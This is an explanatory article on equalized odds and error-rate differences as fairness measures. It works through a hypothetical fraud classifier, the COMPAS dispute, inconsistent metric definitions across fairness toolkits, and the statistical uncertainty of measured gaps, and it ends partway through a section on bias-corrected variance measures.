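# Equalized odds and error-rate differences as measures of discrimination, and the fairness-accuracy frontier

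## What do false-positive and false-negative rates say about how groups are treated?

Equalized odds is a fairness criterion for classifiers, which are statistical models or scoring rules that sort people into two classes, such as likely or unlikely to default on a loan. A false positive is a person the classifier labels positive whose true outcome is negative, and a false negative is a person it labels negative whose true outcome is positive. Equalized odds requires both errors to occur at the same rate in every group, with groups usually defined by a protected attribute such as race or sex. Researchers and journalists read large differences in these rates as possible signs of discrimination.

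Removing differences in error rates between groups often makes a classifier less accurate overall. The fairness-accuracy frontier is the set of achievable combinations of fairness and accuracy in which neither can be improved without reducing the other. Both the error-rate differences and the frontier start from a table of four counts for each group: true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

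### Four counts and the rates they give

A hypothetical agency uses a classifier to choose people for fraud inspections. The true outcome is positive if the person has committed fraud. A positive prediction flags the person, and everyone flagged is inspected. Groups A and B have 1,000 members each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, flagged (true positives, TP) | 400 | 140 |
| Fraud, not flagged (false negatives, FN) | 100 | 60 |
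| No fraud, flagged (false positives, FP) | 150 | 80 |
| No fraud, not flagged (true negatives, TN) | 350 | 720 |

Writers on fairness also use "true positives" and "true negatives" more loosely, to mean everyone whose true outcome is positive or negative, regardless of what the classifier predicted. In this sense, group A has 500 true positives and group B has 200. The base rate is the true positives' share of the group, which is 50% in A and 20% in B.

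The other rates come from dividing one or two of the counts by a total, and much of the confusion in this subject is about which total to divide by.

| Rate | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 30% | 10% |
| False-negative rate (FNR) | FN / (FN + TP) | 20% | 30% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 72.7% | 63.6% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / everyone | 75% | 86% |

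The classifier is correct for 1,610 of the 2,000 people in the two groups, an accuracy of 80.5%. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of actual fraudsters whom the classifier catches. It equals one minus the FNR, so it is 80% in A and 70% in B.

The classifier is harder on group A by both error rates. An honest member of A is three times as likely to be inspected needlessly as an honest member of B, and a fraudster in A is less likely to escape detection. The classifier is also less accurate for A, where it gets 250 people wrong, compared with 140 in B. But among the people it flags, 36.4% in B have done nothing wrong, compared with 27.3% in A. An inspector who wanted to avoid bothering honest people would therefore have more reason to distrust the flags in B.

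Error rates are calculated among people who behaved the same way, while precision is calculated among people who received the same label. An honest person who wonders how likely they are to be inspected therefore needs the false-positive rate, which is the share of honest people who are wrongly flagged. An inspector who sees a flag but does not yet know the truth needs the precision, which is the share of flagged people who were flagged correctly.

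### Burdens and benefits

So far, we have assumed that a flag is bad for the person who gets it. That is true of fraud checks and of bail, where a false positive may mean jail before trial for someone who would have committed no crime if released. In lending, a positive prediction helps the applicant. Suppose the same eight counts describe a bank, where "positive" means that an applicant would repay, and the bank lends to everyone it predicts will repay. The bank refuses 20% of the creditworthy applicants in A and 30% of those in B. It lends to 30% of the applicants in A who will default, but only 10% of those in B. B now has grounds for complaint instead of A, although all the numbers are the same as before.

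A false positive in lending may still harm the borrower, who receives a loan they cannot repay. A false negative in fraud detection benefits the fraudster but harms whoever bears the cost of the fraud. An FPR or FNR measures only how often one kind of mistake occurs, so working out whom those mistakes hurt requires some knowledge of the decision that follows.

### How the base rate enters precision

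The classifier has a lower FPR in B than in A but also lower precision, because fraud is less common in B. Before any flags, the odds that a member of A has committed fraud are 500 to 500, or 1. In B they are 200 to 800, or 0.25. A flag multiplies those odds by TPR/FPR, which statisticians call the positive likelihood ratio. In A the ratio is 0.80/0.30, or about 2.67, so the odds after a flag are about 2.67, a probability of 72.7%. In B the ratio is 0.70/0.10, or 7, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 1.75, a probability of 63.6%. A flag is much stronger evidence of fraud in B, but not by enough to make up for the lower starting odds.

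If A's base rate fell to 20% while its error rates stayed the same, its precision would drop to 40%. The effect is severe when the outcome is rare. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) shows this for COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, whose violence predictions have a likelihood ratio of 4.3. In one Florida dataset with a base rate of 17.3%, 47% of people labeled high-risk went on to commit a violent offense. With the same likelihood ratio, the projected figure is 18% at a base rate of 5%, and 8% at a base rate of 2%.

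### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS also drew wide public attention to error rates. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an article published in May of that year by the news organization ProPublica, reported that the score was biased against Black defendants. It opened with two arrests for petty theft. An 18-year-old Black woman with a juvenile record of misdemeanors had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, and she scored 8 out of 10. A 41-year-old white man who had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery had shoplifted about $86 worth of tools, and he scored 3. Two years later she had no new charges, which made her high score a false positive, while he was serving an eight-year sentence for a later theft, which made his low score a false negative.

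Two cases can't establish error rates, but ProPublica's companion piece, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, provided broader evidence. The reporters obtained 2013 and 2014 scores for 18,610 people from Broward County, Florida. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, because the county used the scores mainly to decide on pretrial release, and matched them to court and jail records. They counted people as reoffending if they were arrested for a new crime within two years, excluding traffic tickets and missed court dates. They calculated the error rates using the 7,214 people with a full two years of records.

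COMPAS gives each person a score from 1 to 10. Northpointe, the company that made it, labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Counting false positives requires choosing a threshold, the lowest score that counts as a positive prediction. ProPublica chose 5, grouping medium and high scores together as "higher risk."

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 1,795 | 1,488 |
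| …of whom rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended | 1,901 | 966 |
| …of whom rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| FPR | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| FNR | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |

The pattern matches that of groups A and B. Black defendants had the higher base rate, FPR and precision, and the lower FNR. The data have flaws. ProPublica matched people to records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) later reported an important error in the files for the two-year analysis.

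Northpointe rejected the conclusion, and *Response to ProPublica*, on the website of equivant, which now sells the software, still defends the score in terms of "accuracy equity" and "predictive parity." According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the company argued that people labeled high-risk reoffended at similar rates in each group. This is a claim about precision, and ProPublica's own table supports it, with rates of 63% and 59%. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) instead describes the reply as a claim about calibration, a stronger property. Precision covers everyone above one threshold, whereas calibration within groups requires that, at each score, people in every group have the positive outcome equally often and at the rate the score indicates. COMPAS scores are whole numbers that don't indicate a rate, so one can test only whether the outcome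 is equally common across groups at each score.

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp ran that test on 5,278 of ProPublica's defendants in their September 2016 rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. Among defendants rated low risk, 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants were rearrested within two years. The rates were 53% and 56% at medium risk, and 73% and 75% at high risk. The rates are close, but Black defendants were rearrested more often than white defendants with the same rating, so these figures don't suggest that the score overstated Black defendants' risk relative to that of white defendants.

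The critics also attacked ProPublica's threshold. Flores and colleagues objected that a tool with three levels makes no yes-or-no predictions, and that analysts who want two classes should try both possible cuts. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* cited the company's own manual, by which medium and high scores both "garner more interest from supervision agencies." The recalculation by Flores and colleagues rather supports ProPublica here:

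| Who counts as positive | FPR, Black | FPR, white | FNR, Black | FNR, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and high | 42% | 22% | 28% | 50% |
| High only | 14% | 5% | 62% | 80% |

Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives and more false negatives in both groups. The gap between their false-positive rates shrinks from 20 percentage points to 9, but the ratio grows from about two to nearly three. Black defendants who did not reoffend are more likely to be wrongly flagged at either threshold.

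Plotting TPR against FPR for every possible threshold gives a ROC curve. The better the score separates the two outcomes, the more the curve bows toward the upper left corner, where the TPR is high and the FPR is low. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. Flores and colleagues found AUCs of 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants. The difference was not significant, and they took this as evidence against bias. ProPublica complained that Northpointe had smoothed its own ROC curves, hiding differences between the groups.

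The table above suggests that the two groups' curves lie close together. For white defendants, the lower threshold gives an FPR of 22% and a TPR of 50%. A straight line between the two points for Black defendants reaches a TPR of about 48% at the same FPR. But a single threshold puts Black defendants much further up the curve than white defendants, where larger shares of both reoffenders and non-reoffenders are flagged. Similar curves therefore do not rebut a complaint about unequal error rates.

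The regressions in the dispute also differ in what they hold fixed. ProPublica's held the outcome fixed, as an error rate does. It controlled for prior crimes, age, gender and whether the person later reoffended, and found Black defendants 45% more likely to get a higher score. Flores and colleagues thought it backward to predict a score from something that happened after it. They held the score fixed, as calibration does, and found that race added nothing significant to the prediction of who reoffends.

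The false-positive rate is easily confused with the share of people rated higher risk who did not reoffend, and ProPublica confused them in its public answer to the company. It wrote that 45% of "black, higher risk defendants" were misclassified, against 23% of white ones, but those are the shares of non-reoffenders who were rated higher risk. Among defendants rated higher risk, 37% of Black and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend, so the rate ProPublica described was higher for white defendants. ProPublica's technical response contains a similar mistake. It inferred from positive likelihood ratios of 1.61 for Black and 2.23 for white defendants that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. The ratio measures how much a higher score raises the odds of reoffending, and those odds started lower for white defendants. Among defendants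 with higher scores, 59% of white and 63% of Black defendants reoffended.

None of this refutes ProPublica's main finding, which rests on the counts. Northpointe did not dispute the pattern. It called the pattern "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores differ in distribution, and said that the error rates were of no practical use to people working in criminal justice. The statistician Andrew Gelman, whom ProPublica consulted, thought that the system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's. Each side could be right about its own measure, because the two measures cannot in general both be equal across groups when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

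### The same argument in the 1970s

Psychologists had already debated how to measure bias in school and employment tests. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces this work to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prompted the question of whether such tests discriminated. Anne Cleary proposed early on that a test is biased if its predictions are consistently too high or too low for members of some group. This definition resembles calibration, and others soon objected that it ignored false-positive and false-negative rates, which differ between groups when base rates do.

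In 1971 Robert Thorndike proposed an alternative, that the number of people selected, divided by the number who would succeed, should be the same in each group. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed equal true-positive rates, and Robert Linn described equal precision without advocating it. By 1976 Petersen and Novick had considered equal true-positive and true-negative rates together, which is now called equalized odds.

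Groups A and B fail all of these tests except Thorndike's. Group A has 550 flags for 500 fraudsters and group B has 220 for 200, so the ratio is exactly 1.1 in both. COMPAS fails Thorndike's test. ProPublica made much the same comparison in 2016 when it pointed out that the score put 59% of Black defendants in the higher-risk class, although 51% reoffended, and 35% of white defendants, although 39% did.

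The testing researchers found no way to choose among the definitions. Several, including Thorndike and Linn, concluded that the choice depended on values that could not be derived from the statistics. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, the search for a quantitative definition of test fairness seems to have stopped right after 1976.

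## How are equalized odds and the error-rate differences defined?

Petersen and Novick considered the idea of equalized odds in 1976, and Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) gave it its present name and defined it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Let Y be a person's true outcome, Ŷ the classifier's prediction and G the person's group. The classifier satisfies equalized odds if Ŷ and G are statistically independent given Y. For example, if we already know whether someone committed fraud, learning their group doesn't help us guess whether the classifier flagged them.

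The definition involves only these three variables. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious" because they do not depend on which features a model uses or how it combines them. An auditor could check the fraud classifier from its eight counts without seeing the model.

### From independence to two equalities

Independence given Y means that, for every label ŷ, outcome y and group g,

P(Ŷ = ŷ | Y = y, G = g) = P(Ŷ = ŷ | Y = y).

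The group does not appear on the right, so the probability on the left must be the same in every group. Two labels and two outcomes give four such conditions, but two are redundant, because the chance of a negative label is one minus the chance of a positive label. For groups A and B, that leaves:

- P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B), which means equal TPRs and therefore equal FNRs.
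- P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B), which means equal FPRs.

The fraud classifier fails both, with TPRs of 80% and 70% and FPRs of 30% and 10%.

Each equality is also a criterion on its own. Equal opportunity requires only equal TPRs, and predictive equality requires only equal FPRs. Hardt and colleagues introduced equal opportunity for cases where Y = 1 is the advantaged outcome, such as repaying a loan. People who would repay should have the same chance of getting the loan whatever their group, but the criterion requires nothing for those who would default. In the fraud example, equal opportunity would only require the agency to catch the same share of fraudsters in each group, while predictive equality would protect honest people. If the agency instead called honesty the positive outcome, the two criteria would swap places, but equalized odds would stay the same because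 it includes both.

Many writers call the full criterion "separation." *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) also lists "conditional procedure accuracy equality," "error rate balance" and "disparate mistreatment." The last term is the loosest. It refers to a failure to meet the criterion rather than to the criterion itself, and it can also cover differences in the overall error rate or in the share of flags that are wrong.

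### The contrast with demographic parity

Demographic parity ignores the true outcome and requires P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B). The fraud classifier flags 55% of A and 22% of B, a gap of 33 percentage points. Hardt and colleagues repeated two objections from earlier work by Dwork and others. The first is that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the acceptance rates matched. The second is that when base rates differ, demographic parity rules out a classifier that never makes a mistake.

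A perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds because its TPR is 100% and its FPR is 0% in every group, whatever the base rates. In the fraud example, it would flag 50% of group A and 20% of group B, missing demographic parity by 30 percentage points.

A useless classifier can also satisfy equalized odds, for example by flagging nobody, flagging everyone, or flagging each person at random with a 30% chance. Hardt and colleagues write that the criterion "enforces that the accuracy is equally high in all demographics," but it makes accuracy equal only among people with the same true outcome, not overall. If both groups had an FPR of 10% and a TPR of 70%, the classifier would be right about 80% of A and 86% of B, because it would do worse on fraudsters than on honest people and A has a larger share of fraudsters.

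A simple identity connects the two criteria. A group's rate of positive predictions is its base rate times its TPR, plus the rest of the group times its FPR. For A, this is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) uses the identity to separate three sources of a demographic parity gap: the TPR gap, the FPR gap and unequal base rates. If we weight each source by the average of the two groups' values, the 33 points divide as follows:

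- The FPR gap contributes 0.65 × 0.20, or 13 points.
- The TPR gap contributes 0.35 × 0.10, or 3.5 points.
- The base rates contribute 0.30 × (0.75 − 0.20), or 16.5 points.

Half of the gap therefore comes from the higher rate of fraud in A, which equalized odds does not count against the classifier.

### Measuring how far a classifier falls short

Real classifiers rarely satisfy equalized odds exactly, so researchers measure the shortfall in several ways. In this table, Δ is the rate in A minus the rate in B.

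| Measure | Formula | Fraud example |
|---|---|---|
| FPR difference | ΔFPR | +0.20 |
| FNR difference | ΔFNR | −0.10 |
| TPR difference, or equal opportunity difference | ΔTPR | +0.10 |
| Equalized odds difference | the larger of the absolute ΔFPR and the absolute ΔTPR | 0.20 |
| Mean absolute odds difference | ½ (absolute ΔFPR + absolute ΔTPR) | 0.15 |
| Average odds difference | ½ (ΔFPR + ΔTPR) | +0.15 |
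| Mean of the signed FPR and FNR gaps | ½ (ΔFPR + ΔFNR) | +0.05 |
| FPR ratio | FPR in A / FPR in B | 3.0 |
| FNR ratio | FNR in A / FNR in B | 0.67 |

ΔTPR is the negative of ΔFNR, so measures that use absolute gaps come out the same with either rate, but signed averages do not.

The average odds difference measures how much more often the classifier flags A than B among people who behaved the same way. The classifier flags honest members of A 20 points more often and fraudsters in A 10 points more often, so the average is 15 points. The mean of the signed FPR and FNR gaps instead measures how much more often the classifier errs on A than on B. It equals the difference in balanced error rate, which is the average of a group's FPR and FNR. That rate is 25% in A and 20% in B, so the mean gap is 5 points.

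For any pair of gaps, the absolute values of these two signed averages add up to the equalized odds difference (0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20), and the larger absolute value is the mean absolute odds difference (0.15). Someone who reports only one signed average leaves out either the tendency to flag one group more or the difference in how many mistakes the classifier makes.

### How the average odds difference can hide large gaps

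Suppose a second classifier has an FPR of 0.30 in A and 0.10 in B, and a TPR of 0.60 in A and 0.80 in B. It wrongly flags honest members of A three times as often as honest members of B, and it misses 40% of the fraudsters in A but only 20% of those in B. The FPR gap is +0.20 and the TPR gap is −0.20, so the average odds difference is zero. The other three summary measures (the equalized odds difference, the mean absolute odds difference and the mean of the signed FPR and FNR gaps) are all 0.20. The classifier has no overall tendency to flag A more, but it is much worse at telling fraudsters from honest people in A than in B.

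Some documentation would lead a user to miss this. AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit from IBM, notes under its average odds difference that "A value of 0 indicates equality of odds." The Alan Turing Institute's *Average Odds Difference* describes zero as "perfect fairness under the equalized odds criterion," but also warns that the two gaps can offset each other. Holistic AI's *holisticai.bias.metrics.average_odds_diff* gives −0.1 to 0.1 as the acceptable range, so the second classifier would pass with the best possible score.

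When a contributor proposed adding an "average odds" function to Fairlearn, another open-source toolkit, its maintainers discussed the problem on the page for the proposed change, *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*. A reviewer pointed out that the signs can cancel in AIF360's version. The reviewer also disliked the name, because the function doesn't average odds in the statistical sense (the probability of an event divided by one minus that probability). Another participant was surprised that AIF360 allowed the cancellation, since people look at FPR and TPR separately to avoid it. One maintainer generally advised people to report the FPR and FNR as two numbers. Fairlearn's equalized odds function now takes either the worst case or the mean of the absolute gaps.

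### Signs, reference groups and labels

Fairlearn subtracts the lowest group's rate from the highest group's, so its result is never negative and doesn't show which group has the higher rate. In AIF360, the user names an unprivileged and a privileged group, and the library subtracts the privileged group's rate from the unprivileged group's, so swapping the groups reverses the sign. Fidelity's *About Algorithmic Fairness*, which documents the Jurity library, describes Jurity's "Average Odds" as the average of the differences in FPR and TPR. But the formula subtracts the TPRs in the opposite order to the FPRs, which gives the mean of the signed FPR and FNR gaps.

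The next table treats a flag as the positive prediction. Where the order of the groups matters, A comes first.

| Library | Measure | Fraud example | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Equalized odds difference, worst case (the default) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Fairlearn | Equalized odds difference, mean | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| AIF360 | Equalized odds difference | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| AIF360 | Average absolute odds difference | 0.15 | 0.20 |
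| AIF360 | Average odds difference | +0.15 | 0 |
| Holistic AI | Average odds difference | +0.15 | 0 |
| Fidelity | Average odds | +0.05 | +0.20 |

AIF360 has two names for the mean absolute version. One is "average odds error", used in its interface for scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library. Some packages for the programming language R don't use averages. The *fair equalized odds* metric in yardstick takes a maximum, and *eval_eq_odds* reports the FNR and FPR separately, with a difference and a ratio for each.

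The results also depend on which label counts as positive. In AIF360, "positive" means the favorable label, which in a fraud check is not being flagged. The TPR then becomes the share of honest people who are not flagged, 70% in A and 90% in B. The FPR becomes the share of fraudsters who are not flagged, 20% in A and 30% in B. With A as the unprivileged group, the average odds difference changes from +0.15 to −0.15, and the equal opportunity difference changes from +0.10 to −0.20. In Holistic AI, a negative average indicates bias against the first group and a positive one indicates bias against the second, which makes sense only if a positive prediction is a benefit. A user who entered flags as positives would get +0.15 and conclude that the fraud classifier was biased against B.

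IBM's *Average odds difference metric*, part of the documentation for its commercial platform, describes the measure as a difference in false-positive and false-negative rates but lists formulas for the false-positive and true-positive rates, so the definition is ambiguous. The fraud example gives +0.05 with false-negative rates and +0.15 with true-positive rates. The page also gives the range as 0 to 1 and then explains what values below 0 mean. IBM's *Average absolute odds difference metric* mixes the same rates, but this doesn't change the result because the absolute gaps in false-negative and true-positive rates are equal. IBM's *Watson OpenScale fairness metrics*, an older page, subtracts the reference group's rate from the monitored group's in related measures such as the error rate difference.

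### One name for several formulas

*AI Fairness 360* (2018), the paper that introduced AIF360, defines the average odds difference as the mean of the signed FPR and TPR differences. *FairRF* (2026) uses the same formula and abbreviates it to AOD. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) uses the same name and abbreviation for the mean of the absolute differences. For the second classifier, the signed version is therefore 0 and the absolute version is 0.20. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) uses the name for a maximum over all possible outcomes.

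The abbreviation EOD is used even less consistently. In *KAISEN* (2026), on auditing clinical risk models, it is the equalized odds difference, meaning the larger absolute gap, which is 0.20 for the fraud classifier. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), it is the equal opportunity difference, meaning the signed TPR gap, which is +0.10 for the same classifier. *A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naive Bayes* (2026) also uses EOD for equal opportunity, but it interprets a positive EOD as a higher TPR for the privileged group, while its separate FPR measure is positive when the unprivileged group has the higher FPR.

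Numbers from different papers are comparable only if the formulas match, and a few papers make their definitions explicit. Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, write EoD for the maximum and EoOpp for the absolute TPR gap. Restrepo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, a benchmark for models that read retinal photographs, state that their equalized odds gap is the maximum and "not the average." *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) instead averages over the two outcome classes.

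### Gaps and ratios

A gap is how many more people per hundred are affected in one group than in another, and a ratio is how many times as often people in one group are affected. The two can rank disparities in opposite orders when rates are low. In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) showed models pictures of faces and recorded how often they gave adverse answers, such as that a person looked sick. Gaps and ratios are calculated the same way for these adverse-answer rates as for error rates.

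| Model, on healthcare questions | Lowest group rate | Highest group rate | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, by race | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.8 points | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, by gender | 46.2% | 58.0% | 11.8 points | 1.3 |

Per 1,000 answers, the gap amounts to 8 extra adverse answers for InternVL3 and 118 for Llama. But InternVL3's adverse answers were nine times as frequent for the most affected group as for the least affected. Khazaie and colleagues report both the gap and the ratio, which seems the safest practice. The two measures also moved in opposite directions for COMPAS, where raising the threshold narrowed the FPR gap but increased the ratio.

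Another weakness of ratios is that they depend on whether we count errors or correct decisions. If two groups have FPRs of 0.9% and 0.1%, one is nine times the other, but their true-negative rates, 99.1% and 99.9%, have a ratio close to 1. The difference is 0.8 percentage points either way. Fairlearn's equalized odds ratio divides the lowest group's rate by the highest group's, for both TPR and FPR, and returns the smaller result. For the fraud classifier this is 0.33, from the FPRs. Because the ratio uses the TPR instead of the FNR, it can understate differences in missed cases. If a screening test catches 99% of cases in one group and 95% in another, the TPR ratio is 0.96, although the test misses cases five times as often in the second group.

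Fixed cutoffs can mislead for the same reason. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) treats a demographic parity difference below 0.1 as broadly acceptable, and calls this a research convention rather than a legal standard. Applied to FPRs, that cutoff would pass any classifier with an FPR below 10% in every group, even if one group's rate were many times another's. The best-known ratio cutoff is the American four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Because the rule compares selection rates, it tests demographic parity rather than equalized odds.

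### More than two groups

With more than two groups, equalized odds requires all of them to have the same FPR and the same TPR. Fairlearn computes the range of each rate across groups (the highest value minus the lowest) and, by default, reports the larger range. Suppose a group C joins the fraud example, with an FPR of 0.15 and a TPR of 0.55. The FPR range is still 0.20, between A and B, but the TPR range becomes 0.25, between A and C, so the equalized odds difference rises to 0.25. Adding a group can never reduce a range, so auditing more groups will tend to produce a larger difference for the same classifier.

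Fairlearn can also compare each group's rates with the overall rates and report the largest difference. Across A and B together, the FPR is 230 out of 1,300, or 17.7%. Group A's FPR is 12.3 points higher, the largest difference for either rate, so the result is 0.12 instead of 0.20. A large group pulls the overall rate toward its own, which makes its difference look smaller. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) avoids this by comparing each subgroup with everyone outside it. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* computes ratios between two groups chosen in advance, such as the lowest and highest income quartiles of loan applicants. Its ratios can therefore be above or below 1, and which direction is harmful depends on the outcome.

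Groups can also overlap. A classifier may treat men and women alike, and two racial groups alike, while treating their intersections very differently. Suppose the four intersections contain equal numbers of honest people and have these FPRs:

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Group B | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Both | 20% | 20% | 20% |

An audit by race alone or by sex alone would find no FPR gap, but the gap between women in A and women in B is 20 points. Measuring each intersection separately reveals this gap, but the number of subgroups grows quickly. Two sexes, five racial groups and three age bands make 30 subgroups, some of them too small for reliable error rates. *FairRF* summarizes such subgroups with the difference between the highest and lowest scores and with the average score, which can look good even when one small subgroup fares badly.

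### Several outcomes, and scores

The conditional-independence definition applies unchanged to more than two outcomes. For each true outcome, every group must have the same chance of each possible label. With K outcomes and K labels, this gives K(K − 1) separate equalities between any two groups, which is two in the binary case and six with three outcomes.

Two groups can have equal TPRs for every class and still face different kinds of errors. For example, a hospital's model might sort patients into mild, moderate and severe cases, and correctly label 70% of severe cases in both groups. If it labels the remaining severe cases moderate in one group and mild in the other, the TPRs match, but the second group's errors are more dangerous. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* takes the largest TPR or FPR difference over all outcomes, which catches some of these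 differences. However, the FPR for "mild" combines moderate and severe patients, so the reliable check is to compare the groups' full tables of predicted labels by true outcome.

Hardt and colleagues extend the definition to numerical scores, which satisfy equalized odds if they are independent of the group given the true outcome. At every threshold, the share of honest people who score above it is then the same in each group, as is the share of fraudsters. Applying any one threshold to all groups therefore gives a classifier that satisfies equalized odds. The groups' ROC curves are also identical, with each threshold at the same point on every curve.

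Two groups' ROC curves can also have the same shape while a given threshold falls at different points on them. Hardt and colleagues call these "matching" curves. Adding a constant to every score in one group has this effect, because the score still ranks people within the group just as well but a common threshold flags more of them. COMPAS comes close to this case, with similar curves for Black and white defendants.

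An FPR has no direct meaning when the true outcome is a number, such as income. Researchers can still test whether predictions and group are independent given the outcome. One measure of any dependence is conditional mutual information, the amount of information that predictions carry about the group once the outcome is known.

AIF360 also defines error rates for scores between 0 and 1. Its "generalized" FPR is the average score among people whose true label is negative, so it needs no threshold. But groups with equal averages can have different error rates once a threshold is applied. If every honest person in one group scores 0.3, while 30% of honest people in another score 1 and the rest score 0, the generalized FPR is 0.3 in both groups, but a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would wrongly flag nobody in the first group and 30% of honest people in the second.

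## How far can a measured error-rate gap be trusted?

An auditor measures error rates on a sample of people but usually wants to know how the classifier treats people outside that sample. The gap in the sample may differ from the true gap by chance. It may also mislead if the data contain errors in the recorded outcomes or groups, or if the agency later changes the threshold or screens a different population.

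### Sampling error

Suppose two groups have error rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ independently sampled people. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of its chance error, is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the measured gap gives an approximate 95% confidence interval. For an FPR gap, n₁ and n₂ count only people whose true outcome is negative. For a TPR or FNR gap, they count only people whose true outcome is positive. An audit of thousands of people can therefore estimate a gap from only a few dozen of them.

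| Gap in the fraud example | People compared | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR, 20 points | 500 honest people in A, 800 in B | 2.3 points | 15.5 to 24.5 |
| TPR, 10 points | 500 fraudsters in A, 200 in B | 3.7 points | 2.7 to 17.3 |
| TPR, 10 points | 500 fraudsters in A, 50 in B | 6.7 points | −3.2 to 23.2 |

In the last row, the audit includes only 50 fraudsters from B, of whom the classifier caught 35. The gap is still 10 points, but the interval now includes zero. Adding more people from A would barely narrow the interval, which would run from −2.7 to 22.7 points even if the auditor knew A's TPR exactly. If the true gap were 10 points, an audit of this size would have only about a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant gap. To raise that chance to 80%, the auditor would need about 220 fraudsters from B.

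*Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes this instability in models that predict people's occupations. The TPR gap between women and men was usually negative for surgeons, but it turned positive in some small samples. With 10,000 observations, the model labeled only 41 people in the test set as surgeons, compared with 903 with 120,000 observations. For small samples, the study recommends demographic parity, which doesn't measure errors but gives a steadier estimate because it uses everyone, whatever their true outcome.

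### Intervals and tests for both error rates

The bootstrap gives an interval without a formula. A program draws a new sample of the same size from the audited people, with replacement, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the gap, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The R function *eval_eq_odds* uses 2,500 resamples by default. The method works for ratios as well as gaps, but it can't supply information that the sample lacks. If a classifier caught all ten fraudsters in a small group, the TPR will be 100% in every resample, and the interval for that group will have zero width.

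Equalized odds requires two equalities, so testing it gives two chances of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 9.75%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% between the tests, so each gap gets a 97.5% interval. In the fraud example, these wider intervals are 14.8 to 25.2 points for the FPR gap and 1.7 to 18.3 points for the TPR gap. The auditor rejects equalized odds if either interval excludes zero, and here both do.

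A gap that isn't statistically significant may still be large. An auditor who wants to show that two groups have similar error rates should choose a tolerance in advance, say 5 points, and check that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within it. With 50 fraudsters in B, the interval extends 13 points on either side of the estimate, so even a measured gap of zero would fail this check.

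### Why the largest gap is biased upward

Suppose ten groups each contain 50 honest people and the true FPR is 20% in every group. By chance, the measured FPR will be above 20% in some groups and below it in others. The difference between the highest and the lowest will average about 17 points, although the true difference is zero. With 500 honest people per group, it will still average 5.5 points.

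Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that this upward bias affects many summaries of group differences, including the range that Fairlearn reports. Chance errors in a signed gap between two groups cancel out on average, but taking an absolute value or a maximum makes errors in both directions look like unfairness. The bias is greatest when some groups are small. In Adult, a popular dataset for testing fairness methods, some combinations of race and gender contain fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band contain only one. Auditors sometimes drop such groups, which stabilizes the results but excludes those people from the audit.

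Lum and colleagues propose measuring the variance of the groups' rates instead, because its bias has a simple form:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error.

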